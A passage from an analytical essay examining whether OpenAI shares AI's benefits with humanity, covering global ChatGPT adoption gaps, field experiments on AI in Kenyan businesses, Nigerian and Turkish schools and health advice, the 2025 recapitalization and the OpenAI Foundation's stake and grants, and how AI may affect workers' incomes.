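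All of this depends on OpenAI's categories and on data that outsiders can't check message by message. For another paper with the main title *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, with names and contact details removed. The donors supplied 202,590 conversations and stated their own age and gender.

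Personal matters accounted for 55 to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as paid work. The researchers also found uses that don't show up in OpenAI's broad topic categories. Indians and Brazilians often asked about health, Pakistanis translated between Urdu and English, and Nigerians asked about current affairs. Religious questions were common in both Nigeria and Pakistan. Someone who translates a government form with ChatGPT benefits from it, but OpenAI's statistics might count the conversation only as "writing".

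The donated histories also show how unevenly people use ChatGPT. Donors had 162 conversations on average, but the median was 60, and a quarter of donors had 15 or fewer. The donors aren't typical of their countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited them through Clickworker, a website for small paid online tasks, so all of them were comfortable online. Many were students, and two-thirds were men. People with less experience of computers would probably use ChatGPT less, and perhaps for different things.

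### Is the gap between countries closing?

OpenAI says poorer countries are catching up. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. In the data from June 2026, relative growth since July 2023 was fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, the United Nations measure of income, health and education.

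ChatGPT use can grow faster in poor countries than in rich ones while the gap between them widens. Suppose use rises from 1% to 4% of the population in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one. Use has grown by 300% in the poor country and 50% in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 19 percentage points to 26.

OpenAI's country rankings have a similar limitation. They order countries by messages per person but don't show how far apart the countries are. In the August 2026 release, which covered 144 countries, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most between the first and second quarters of the year. A country could rise by passing others that hardly use ChatGPT, even as its messages per person fell further behind Singapore's.

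India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, second only to the United States, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. But that was only about 7% of Indians. India had about 11% of ChatGPT's users, although it has about 18% of the world's people.

Figures from outside OpenAI are less encouraging. Microsoft, a large OpenAI shareholder, estimates the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product. It bases its estimates on anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, which Microsoft published in January 2026, compares the wealthier countries of the Global North with those of the Global South.

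| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | +1.8 points |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | +1.0 point |
| Gap | 9.8 points | 10.6 points | +0.8 points |

Use grew by about 8% from its starting level in both groups. The gap still widened because the richer countries started higher.

The *Anthropic Economic Index* of September 2025 found an even steeper pattern among users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country scores 1 when the two shares are equal. Singapore scored about 4.6, India about 0.27 and Nigeria about 0.2. Across countries, each 1% increase in income per person went with about 0.7% more use per person, so a country twice as rich would have roughly 60% more use per person.

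Claude attracts an unusually large number of programmers, so Anthropic's index probably overstates how unequal AI use is overall. ChatGPT may well be spreading more evenly than its rivals, likely in part because of its free accounts. But fast growth in poor countries doesn't by itself show that they are catching up, and the one broad measure available from outside OpenAI suggests that they weren't catching up in 2025.

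### Who is left out?

About 7.1 billion people do not use ChatGPT in a given week. Lack of an internet connection is the largest barrier that OpenAI can't remove by cutting its prices. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 2.2 billion people were offline. In low-income countries, 23% of people used the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries.

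OpenAI also doesn't offer ChatGPT in several countries, including mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These four have nearly 1.7 billion people, a fifth of humanity. The decision is only partly OpenAI's, since American sanctions apply to some of these countries and the Chinese government blocks many foreign services. Some people there can still use capable chatbots from Chinese companies, but it would be odd to credit OpenAI with keeping its promise to them when the benefit comes from its competitors. OpenAI leaves unserved countries out of its adoption statistics. Some people there probably reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and OpenAI acknowledges on its methodology page that VPNs can lead it to place users in the wrong country.

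Roughly 1.3 billion people are online in these countries. Subtracting them and everyone offline from ChatGPT's non-users leaves about 3.6 billion people, including children, who are online where ChatGPT is available but don't use it in a given week. This is the largest group of non-users. Some of them use Gemini or an assistant inside WhatsApp. Others may see no use for a chatbot, distrust it, or not know what to ask. OpenAI has said little about how many people fall into each group, though the answer would show whether it needs cheaper products, better teaching, or no changes.

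Language keeps some people with access to ChatGPT from getting its full value. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since 2023, but OpenAI limited that comparison to languages with at least a million active users, a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite research in which leading models leaned toward the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and made mistakes about religion, food and names elsewhere. A farmer who describes a crop disease in a minor language may unknowingly get a worse answer than one who describes it in English.

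Age rules exclude another large group. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. Some schools are stricter. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026) reports that New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A seven-year-old kept off ChatGPT can still gain from a parent's better-informed decisions or a teacher's better lesson, and may learn more without a chatbot, so the exclusion isn't obviously a failure to share ChatGPT's benefits. OpenAI's published data can't settle whether it is, since most of its analyses leave out everyone under 18.

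### What happens when people get access?

People who choose to use ChatGPT differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups is weak evidence of its effects on users. An ambitious student may use it more and also get better grades for other reasons. Experiments avoid this problem by giving AI to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the rest.

#### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most relevant experiments for a promise about all humanity. The experiment followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Half got a business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide.

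On average, the AI adviser had no effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did about 15 to 20% better with the adviser than similar owners without it, depending on the version of the paper, but those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 to 10% worse.

The owners had access to the same model at the same price, so unequal access can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that the value of business advice depends on which suggestions the owner follows. A shopkeeper with healthy sales can afford to try a suggested discount and drop it if it fails, but one who is nearly out of cash may not recover. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models free users have now, and a better model might do less damage. But the experiment shows that giving everyone the same tool can widen the gap between them.

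Writing experiments have found the reverse. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better, and the weaker writers gained most. The AI can do most of the work on a press release because the brief is clear, but the user's own judgment counts for more in running a shop, which requires many decisions that the AI has no information about.

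#### Schools in Nigeria and Turkey

Tutoring is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and a World Bank trial in Nigeria found large gains from AI tutoring. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti et al., 2025) studied first-year senior secondary students who volunteered for a six-week after-school program. Those who won places by lottery practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers. Copilot, like ChatGPT, ran on GPT-4.

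Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of students who didn't get a place, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On a wider test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31. The researchers judged this equivalent to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, though that comparison reflects how little students were learning in ordinary classes as much as it reflects the power of the tool. Girls gained more than boys, and students with better grades gained more than others.

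The trial tested a whole program. Lottery winners had a computer, a teacher, prepared lessons and extra hours of English, and the other students had none of these. Some of the improvement would presumably have occurred if the teachers had taught the extra hours themselves. A Nigerian teenager who opens a free ChatGPT account at home gets only one part of what the trial provided.

An experiment in Turkey suggests what can happen without that support. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly 1,000 high-school students to three groups for mathematics practice. One used only books and notes, another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the third had a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

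During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those who used only books, and students with the tutor did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, because many had been asking the chatbot for the answers. They also didn't realize that they had learned less. The tutor group scored about the same as the books-only group.

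That last result counts against treating heavy use as proof of benefit, because these students chose to use the chatbot, found it helpful and would have looked like satisfied users in OpenAI's data.

Few studies of AI in education can test whether it causes a change in learning. A Stanford review covered in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) examined 1,686 papers and found only 52, about 3%, that could. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither kind of use helped consistently. This fits what happened in Turkey and suggests that the design of a product and the way a teacher uses it matter more than whether students can get an account.

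#### Health advice, with and without a clinician

OpenAI often mentions health as a way that ordinary people benefit from ChatGPT. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having one of ten medical problems and to work out what might be wrong and where to go for help. Some could consult one of three AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

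When the researchers gave the case descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without AI. They were also no better at deciding whether they needed an ambulance, a doctor or rest. Some left out important symptoms, and others got a mix of good and bad suggestions and picked the wrong one.

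OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy in medical answers therefore measure only part of what a patient needs. Newer models may do better if they ask about symptoms a patient forgets to mention. The participants were also acting out an illness, and someone with real chest pain might try harder. Still, the 60-point difference between what the models could do and what people achieved with them is too large for the setting alone to explain.

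AI did more good in a Kenyan trial where clinicians used it. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a system that reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. The study is evidence that the system improved care, but not yet that it improved health, because it didn't find a clear difference in how patients felt afterward.

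The Nairobi patients' visits would not add them to OpenAI's weekly user count, but they are the sort of people the Charter was meant to help. OpenAI helped build and study the system, so it is good evidence that the company can spread benefits in ways other than adding users.

### Can access make people worse off?

The exam results in Turkey raise a wider concern that people may stop learning things that AI does for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers, most early in their careers, to complete a task with a programming library they hadn't used before, and gave half the group an AI assistant. The developers then took a quiz on what they had done.

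Developers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant saved them about two minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who asked the AI to explain its work learned more than those who just took its code. The experiment was small and lasted about an hour. A developer who will always have an assistant may also not need to know the library, but someone still has to notice when the assistant is wrong, and the developers who relied on it hadn't built up that ability.

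For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, practical or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it, and less social with other people.

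The study does not show that ChatGPT made them lonely. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not its length, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The study also had no group that went without ChatGPT. A companion study by OpenAI found that emotional use was concentrated among a small number of people.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If those rates still applied to 1.2 billion users, each group would include about 1.8 million people a week. Suicidal thoughts are common enough that any service this large would have users who experience them, so the estimate isn't evidence that ChatGPT causes them. But at this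 scale, small changes in how ChatGPT responds can help or harm many people.

Expressive conversations may also be becoming more common. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which people expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more over three years among the donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Many of these people were also asking for practical help, and someone who confides a health worry while looking for advice isn't necessarily dependent. OpenAI's 11% is a share of messages rather than conversations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

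### What can a user count show?

The number of users is good evidence of reach, since more than a billion accounts belong to people who can access ChatGPT and think it worth trying. Repeated use is better evidence of benefit, because people tend to abandon products that do nothing for them. OpenAI reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. That comparison leaves out people who sent nothing in the 28 days after they opened an account, so we can learn little from it about those who never took to ChatGPT.

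People are good judges of some benefits, such as when a chatbot finds a film they half remember. They are much worse judges when the result comes later or when they can't see the alternative, as with the Turkish students who thought they had learned as much as everyone else. The benefits of using ChatGPT for education, health and business advice are mostly hard to judge for these reasons, and OpenAI makes its largest claims in these areas.

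Suppose a million business owners in poor countries started using ChatGPT, and it affected them as the AI adviser affected the Kenyan owners. On average, they would earn no more than before. The stronger half would do better, but the weaker half would do worse than if they had used a printed guide. OpenAI's user count would rise by a million, just as it would if every owner had prospered.

OpenAI is unusually well placed to find out what users gain. Software companies routinely give a new feature to some users at random before releasing it to everyone, and OpenAI could work with schools, clinics or lenders to see what happens to the people who get it first. Its collaboration with Penda Health shows that it can do this. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the public dataset it updated in October, covers how many messages people send, their countries and ages, and the subjects of their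 messages, but not whether students passed their exams or business owners made more money.

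## Who owns OpenAI and its future profits?

People can gain a great deal from ChatGPT without owning any of OpenAI. Most of the company belongs to Microsoft, other investors and employees. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, held 26% when the company restructured in October 2025. Before then, the nonprofit had a much smaller stake but was entitled to all profits above certain limits. Whether the public is better off under the new arrangement depends mainly on how much money OpenAI eventually makes.

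### How the profit cap worked

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it expected success to produce far more money than it would owe its investors and staff. Ordinary shares would have given a few early backers a permanent claim on that money. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that a company that built AGI might capture "all future value in the universe", which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

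OpenAI agreed in advance with each investor on a cap on their returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit. It also capped employees' returns, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. TechCrunch gave the example at the time of a $10 million investment, which could return up to $1 billion.

| Profits from a $10 million stake | Investor's share with a 100x cap | Nonprofit's share with a 100x cap | Investor's share without a cap |
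|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion | $100 billion |

The stake can earn up to $1 billion before the cap stops further returns. TechCrunch reported complaints that such a high cap limited profits "in name only", and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would have been enough to attract investors.

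The complaint is weaker for later investors, whose caps were much lower. Microsoft was not part of the first round, which included Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, which OpenAI negotiated individually. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post collecting public information about the caps, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". A cap of six times would limit the return on a $10 million investment to $60 million.

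The same post cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of six times the investment would reach about 37 times after ten years and 230 times after twenty. If the reports were right, the public's claim on OpenAI's profits would shrink even without a restructuring.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In a letter OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman said he was dropping the profit cap because it suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort" rather than many strong companies. A company with no serious rivals could make enormous profits from AGI, but competition would leave less for a nonprofit to collect.

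By this reasoning, investors would also lose nothing by keeping a cap that profits never reach. Their wish to remove the caps suggests that they thought OpenAI could exceed at least some of them. OpenAI could have exceeded single-digit caps without a monopoly on AGI. A sixfold cap, for example, would have limited an investor's returns once OpenAI's profits had repaid the investment six times over, which a very successful ordinary company might do.

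Altman's better practical argument was that the old structure was complex. Stakes with different caps are hard to trade on a stock exchange, where shares have to be interchangeable. Rivals with no caps could also offer investors more. But a single high cap on every share would have kept the shares interchangeable, so the need for simplicity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up the whole claim on profits above the caps.

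### Who got what in 2025

The recapitalization replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft's stake at closing as 27%, which was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

| Owner | Share, October 2025 | Value, October 2025 | Estimated share after the March 2026 funding round |
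|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22% |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 40% |
| Buyers of new shares in March 2026 | None | None | 14% |

The last column is a rough calculation of dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares. In March 2026, investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). They therefore received about 14% of the company, and an existing owner who bought no new shares kept about 86% of their earlier percentage. Microsoft and some other existing investors took part, so they own more than the table shows. New shares for employees would reduce everyone else's percentage a little further.

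The Foundation's stake in OpenAI gained value even as it was diluted. At the March valuation, its 22% was worth about $190 billion, compared with $130 billion for 26% five months earlier. But the Foundation's share of each future dollar of profit fell from 26 cents to about 22 cents, and it will fall again whenever OpenAI sells shares that the Foundation doesn't buy.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, in 2040, which would take growth of almost 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it gets. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but has not given the number of shares.

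A recent tax filing gives some idea of the warrant's value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. Most of the warrant's value comes from the chance that OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history.

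The table doesn't show Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. These rights used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Under the new agreement, Microsoft keeps its access through 2032, and that access now includes AGI. Profits Microsoft makes from its own products go to its shareholders, and the Foundation has no share in them unless Microsoft also pays OpenAI.

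OpenAI has made a small effort to bring in ordinary investors. It raised over $3 billion of the $122 billion from individuals through banks, and announced that several ARK Invest funds would hold its shares, which it described as "further broadening ownership". The individuals' $3 billion bought about 0.35% of the company. The offer reached only people with savings to invest, a small part of the audience for a free chatbot.

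Musk sued to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to the Associated Press' *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026). The verdict concerned his timing, so it is little evidence about whether the public got a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up.

### What is OpenAI worth now?

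OpenAI's last completed funding round, in March 2026, valued the company at $852 billion. On June 8 it confirmed that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, but said the listing might "be a while". *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by September investors were offering to buy in at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

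OpenAI has since lowered its fundraising target. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), citing a Financial Times report of December 1, says the company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. About $11 billion had arrived by early November, and OpenAI now plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027.

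OpenAI currently has no profits to share. It made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and could use up $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year. The company has told investors to expect revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. That looks ambitious, since EconoTimes reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

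The valuation is therefore a bet on profits that may be years away. This matters to the Foundation because nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. If OpenAI's value fell by half, the Foundation would lose nearly half of the money it could spend on helping people, possibly just as rivals were earning most of the money from AI.

### What has the Foundation paid for?

The nonprofit spent little in the years before the restructuring. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its operations into the capped-profit company, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In October 2025, OpenAI's board chair announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical defenses against the risks of AI, but gave no deadline (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

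In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). It appears to be on course. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese article based on New York Times reporting.

| Commitment | Amount | Progress |
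|---|---|---|
| Disease and AI resilience | $25 billion | No deadline at the October 2025 announcement |
| Grants over a year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | $1 billion approved, several hundred million dollars paid |
| Community groups, 2025 fund | $50 million | $40.5 million awarded in December 2025, the rest in 2026 |
| Community groups, 2026 fund | $50 million | Recipients chosen in October 2026 |

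The Foundation's largest known medical project is on Alzheimer's disease. In April, the Foundation was completing more than $100 million in research grants to six institutions, according to Batycka in *AI Healthcare*. Such research could help people in any country, including those who never use ChatGPT, if patients can afford the resulting treatments. The Foundation also plans to pay for health datasets that any researcher can use.

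Its community grants have a narrower reach. The first $40.5 million went to 208 groups, all in the United States, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the second fund's 163 recipients are also all American, in 35 states and Washington, D.C. They include arts groups, local news outlets and organizations that help people with housing or disability benefits. Recipients can choose any company's AI tools or none, so the money isn't simply a way to buy customers for OpenAI. Some of the foundation's newer work has a wider reach, such as a project on AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, announced in September.

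One billion dollars is a lot for a charity to approve in eight months, but it is 0.6% of the $167 billion the Foundation held at the end of 2025. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years. The Foundation has fair reasons to start slowly. As a new foundation, it has to hire people who can judge medical research, and bad grants would waste money meant for public benefit.

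The Foundation's wealth is also mostly on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. As long as OpenAI is losing money, the Foundation has no share of profits to spend. To spend a large part of its fortune, it would probably have to sell shares, which a stock-market listing would make easier. The delay of the listing to 2027 could slow its giving. Selling shares would also reduce its claim on whatever OpenAI earns after AGI, so it has to choose between helping people now and keeping more for later.

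### What does $24 a person mean?

At the March valuation, the Foundation's shares were worth about $190 billion. Its rights to more shares were valued at another $26.8 billion, bringing its holdings to a little over $200 billion in mid-2026. Shared equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, $200 billion would be about $24 each.

That $24 is slightly more than the American price of one month of ChatGPT Plus. At the earlier estimate of 84 cents a month for a free user's text and searches, it would cover more than two years of free use for everyone on Earth. For someone who already has a phone and a connection, two years of a good chatbot could easily be worth more than $24 in cash. This helps OpenAI's case that access is a serious way to share benefits at the company's present size.

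Nobody has this $24, because no individual owns part of the Foundation's stake or can ask for a payment. That makes the arrangement different from proposals to give citizens shares in AI companies. The $24 is also a single sum, not an annual income. If the Foundation invested $200 billion elsewhere and spent a 4% annual return, it would have $8 billion a year to spend, or a little under $1 per person. The Foundation also couldn't sell that many OpenAI shares at once without pushing down the price.

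A charity can do much more good by not dividing its money equally. Twenty-four dollars would change little for a retired couple in Canada, but if the Foundation's research led to a treatment that delayed Alzheimer's by five years, they might value it at many thousands of dollars. The per-person figure is therefore a poor estimate of the good the Foundation could do, but it is more useful for judging scale. Even if the stake grew to ten times its mid-2026 value, it would amount to $240 a person, far too little to live on for someone who lost their job to AI.

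### Did the public lose its claim on extreme profits?

Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the 2025 open letter against an earlier restructuring plan, compares the nonprofit's old and new financial rights in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The old rights, based on reporting from 2023, were about 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps. The new rights are 26% of the equity and the warrant. The coalition says it would be pleased if the new rights were worth as much as the old ones, but that otherwise the change is a loss for the public.

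It also gives OpenAI some credit for the size of the nonprofit's stake. In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion, which would have been 9 to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The final stake was more than four times as large in dollars. The coalition couldn't calculate the value of the rights the nonprofit gave up, because OpenAI has not disclosed the most recent caps.

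OpenAI replies that the Foundation has real wealth now. Taylor wrote that the recapitalization gives it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received only its small equity share until other owners had reached their limits, which could have taken decades or never happened. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), Taylor also wrote that the change would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission requires, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow along with the company.

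#### The break-even point

A simplified example shows how large profits must be for each side to be right. Suppose the old caps let everyone except the nonprofit receive at most $1 trillion in total. The nonprofit would get 2% of profits until the others reached that limit, and all profits after that. Under the new structure, the Foundation gets 26% of all profits.

| Total profits ever paid to owners | Nonprofit under the old caps | Foundation with a 26% stake |
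|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

OpenAI is right if total profits stay below about $1.35 trillion, and the critics are right if profits go higher. A company would reach that total by earning $100 billion a year for thirteen and a half years. The $1 trillion limit is an assumption, but for any combined limit, the new stake is better when total profits are less than about 1.35 times the limit. If the limit were $5 trillion, the break-even point would be about $6.8 trillion. Dilution of the stake to 22% lowers the multiple to 1.28.

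The example treats all the caps as a single combined cap. Investors with low caps would have reached them first, so the nonprofit would have begun collecting sooner. The example also leaves out the warrant, which improves the Foundation's position when profits are very large. But to match the old arrangement at $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26% to 90%, leaving all other owners with a combined 10%. Investors who bought shares at a valuation of $852 billion are very unlikely to have accepted that.

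#### How likely are extreme profits?

Even a small chance of enormous profits could make the old rights worth more on average than the 26% stake. Suppose OpenAI's profits will total either $1 trillion or $20 trillion, with the same $1 trillion limit. At $20 trillion, the old rights would pay $19 trillion and the 26% stake $5.2 trillion. The old rights have the higher average payout if the chance of the $20 trillion outcome is above about 2%. OpenAI can't easily put the chance lower than that, since its whole plan is to build AGI, though people who think AGI is impossible might.

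But the average overstates the value of the old rights in two ways. First, money that arrives in 2026 can pay for research and defenses before AGI exists, while the $19 trillion might arrive long after people needed help. Second, the caps may have been rising. If the combined limit grew by 20% a year from $1 trillion, it would reach $6.2 trillion after ten years, with a break-even point of about $8 trillion, and $38 trillion after twenty, with a break-even point of about $52 trillion. In that case the critics would be right only if the profits were enormous and arrived fairly soon.

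The nonprofit's old claim was also less secure than it looked. The nonprofit gave it up with its own board's consent, six years after creating it and before it had paid anything. A board under pressure from investors might have found it even harder to keep trillions of dollars for the public once the profits had arrived. Ordinary shares have a market price and the same rights to profit as other shareholders' shares, so an attempt to take them from the Foundation for too little would be much more obvious.

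It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had to drop the caps to raise enough capital. It raised $122 billion within six months of dropping them, and some of that money pays for the free tier. If the caps would have prevented this, users gained a better service and the Foundation got a share of a larger company. But investors had accepted caps for years, and the public doesn't know how much they would have paid for shares with returns capped at, say, 50 times their investment. That cap would have affected someone who bought at the $852 billion valuation only after a 50-fold return, and it could have left humanity with both the Foundation's 26% stake and a claim on profits above the cap.

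That claim would have paid the most in the future OpenAI wrote its Charter for. Profits of $10 trillion or more are most plausible if AI does much of the work people are now paid to do, and many of those people would then need another source of income. The old cap worked like insurance against this outcome. In exchange, the Foundation received a stake that is worth more than the old claim if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful technology company, but probably much less if it builds AGI and keeps much of the gains.

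## Can access replace a share of AI income?

Few of the people who gained from electricity owned shares in a power company. They gained because electricity made their wages go further. If AI works the same way, the public lost little when OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim on extreme profits. But if AI lowers what people can earn, free access to ChatGPT would have to make up for the lost income.

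### When AI raises a worker's pay

Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. AI can be both a substitute and a complement for the same person's work. It can take over a task she used to charge for while saving her time on another that only she can do.

A self-employed electrician who completes 20 jobs a month at $300 each brings in $6,000. If ChatGPT writes her quotes and fills in her permit forms, she has time for 25 jobs and brings in $7,500. AI complements her work because it frees hours for wiring, which it can't do. She can get this gain with a free account and no shares in OpenAI.

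Her competitors have free accounts too. If every electrician in town can do 25% more jobs, they will compete for customers and prices will probably fall. At $270 a job, her 25 jobs bring in $6,750, still more than the $6,000 she made before. At $240, they bring in $6,000, so she does more work for the same money and homeowners get the whole benefit. If an electrician is on a salary, her employer may keep the proceeds of the extra five jobs. Even when AI complements a worker, it raises her pay only if customers want enough of the extra work and she can bargain for part of the added revenue.

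### When AI sets the price of the work

Suppose a translator earns $4,000 a month by translating 100 documents at $40 each. An AI model then becomes able to translate them just as well for 50 cents each. Clients have no reason to pay anyone much more than that, so the price of a translation falls to about 50 cents.

The translator can use the same model for free, and it makes her far more productive. But at 50 cents each she would have to sell 8,000 translations a month to earn $4,000, and her clients can get them in seconds without her. Upgrading her account wouldn't help, because her skill is no longer scarce. Access to AI may be valuable in the rest of her life, but it doesn't restore her income.

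Many jobs fall between these two cases. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on each document and a person has to do the rest. A translator can handle 500 documents a month, and the human part of each costs $8 at her old rate of pay. Translators as a group keep all their work only if clients want five times as many documents at the lower price. If demand doubles, clients need 40% of the hours they used to buy.

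In the fully automated case, competition between AI companies determines who gets the translator's lost $4,000. If many companies sell equally good models, clients pay $50 for the 100 translations and save $3,950. If one company has the only good model and charges $30 per document, clients save $1,000 and the company takes in $3,000, nearly all of it profit.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) similarly distinguish the surplus that innovators collect from the changes in wages and other prices that an innovation causes. They also argue that, under plausible conditions, a government could tax the winners enough to compensate the losers. Shares in AI companies would give the translator part of the innovators' surplus, but strong competition leaves little of it to share. A government that wanted to compensate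 her would then have to tax the clients who saved money, or the economy as a whole.

Competition also supports reading the pledge as access, because the $3,950 goes to people who buy translations. The translator buys other things herself, and if AI makes those cheaper, she can live on less. But if her income falls by three-quarters, her living costs would have to fall by three-quarters to leave her as well off. AI can make legal advice and software nearly free, but it does much less to lower her rent.

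### What if AI can do almost everything?

AGI, as the Charter defines it, would put many more workers in the translator's position. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the approach to AGI. It treats work as many small tasks of varying complexity, with machines gradually taking over more complex ones.
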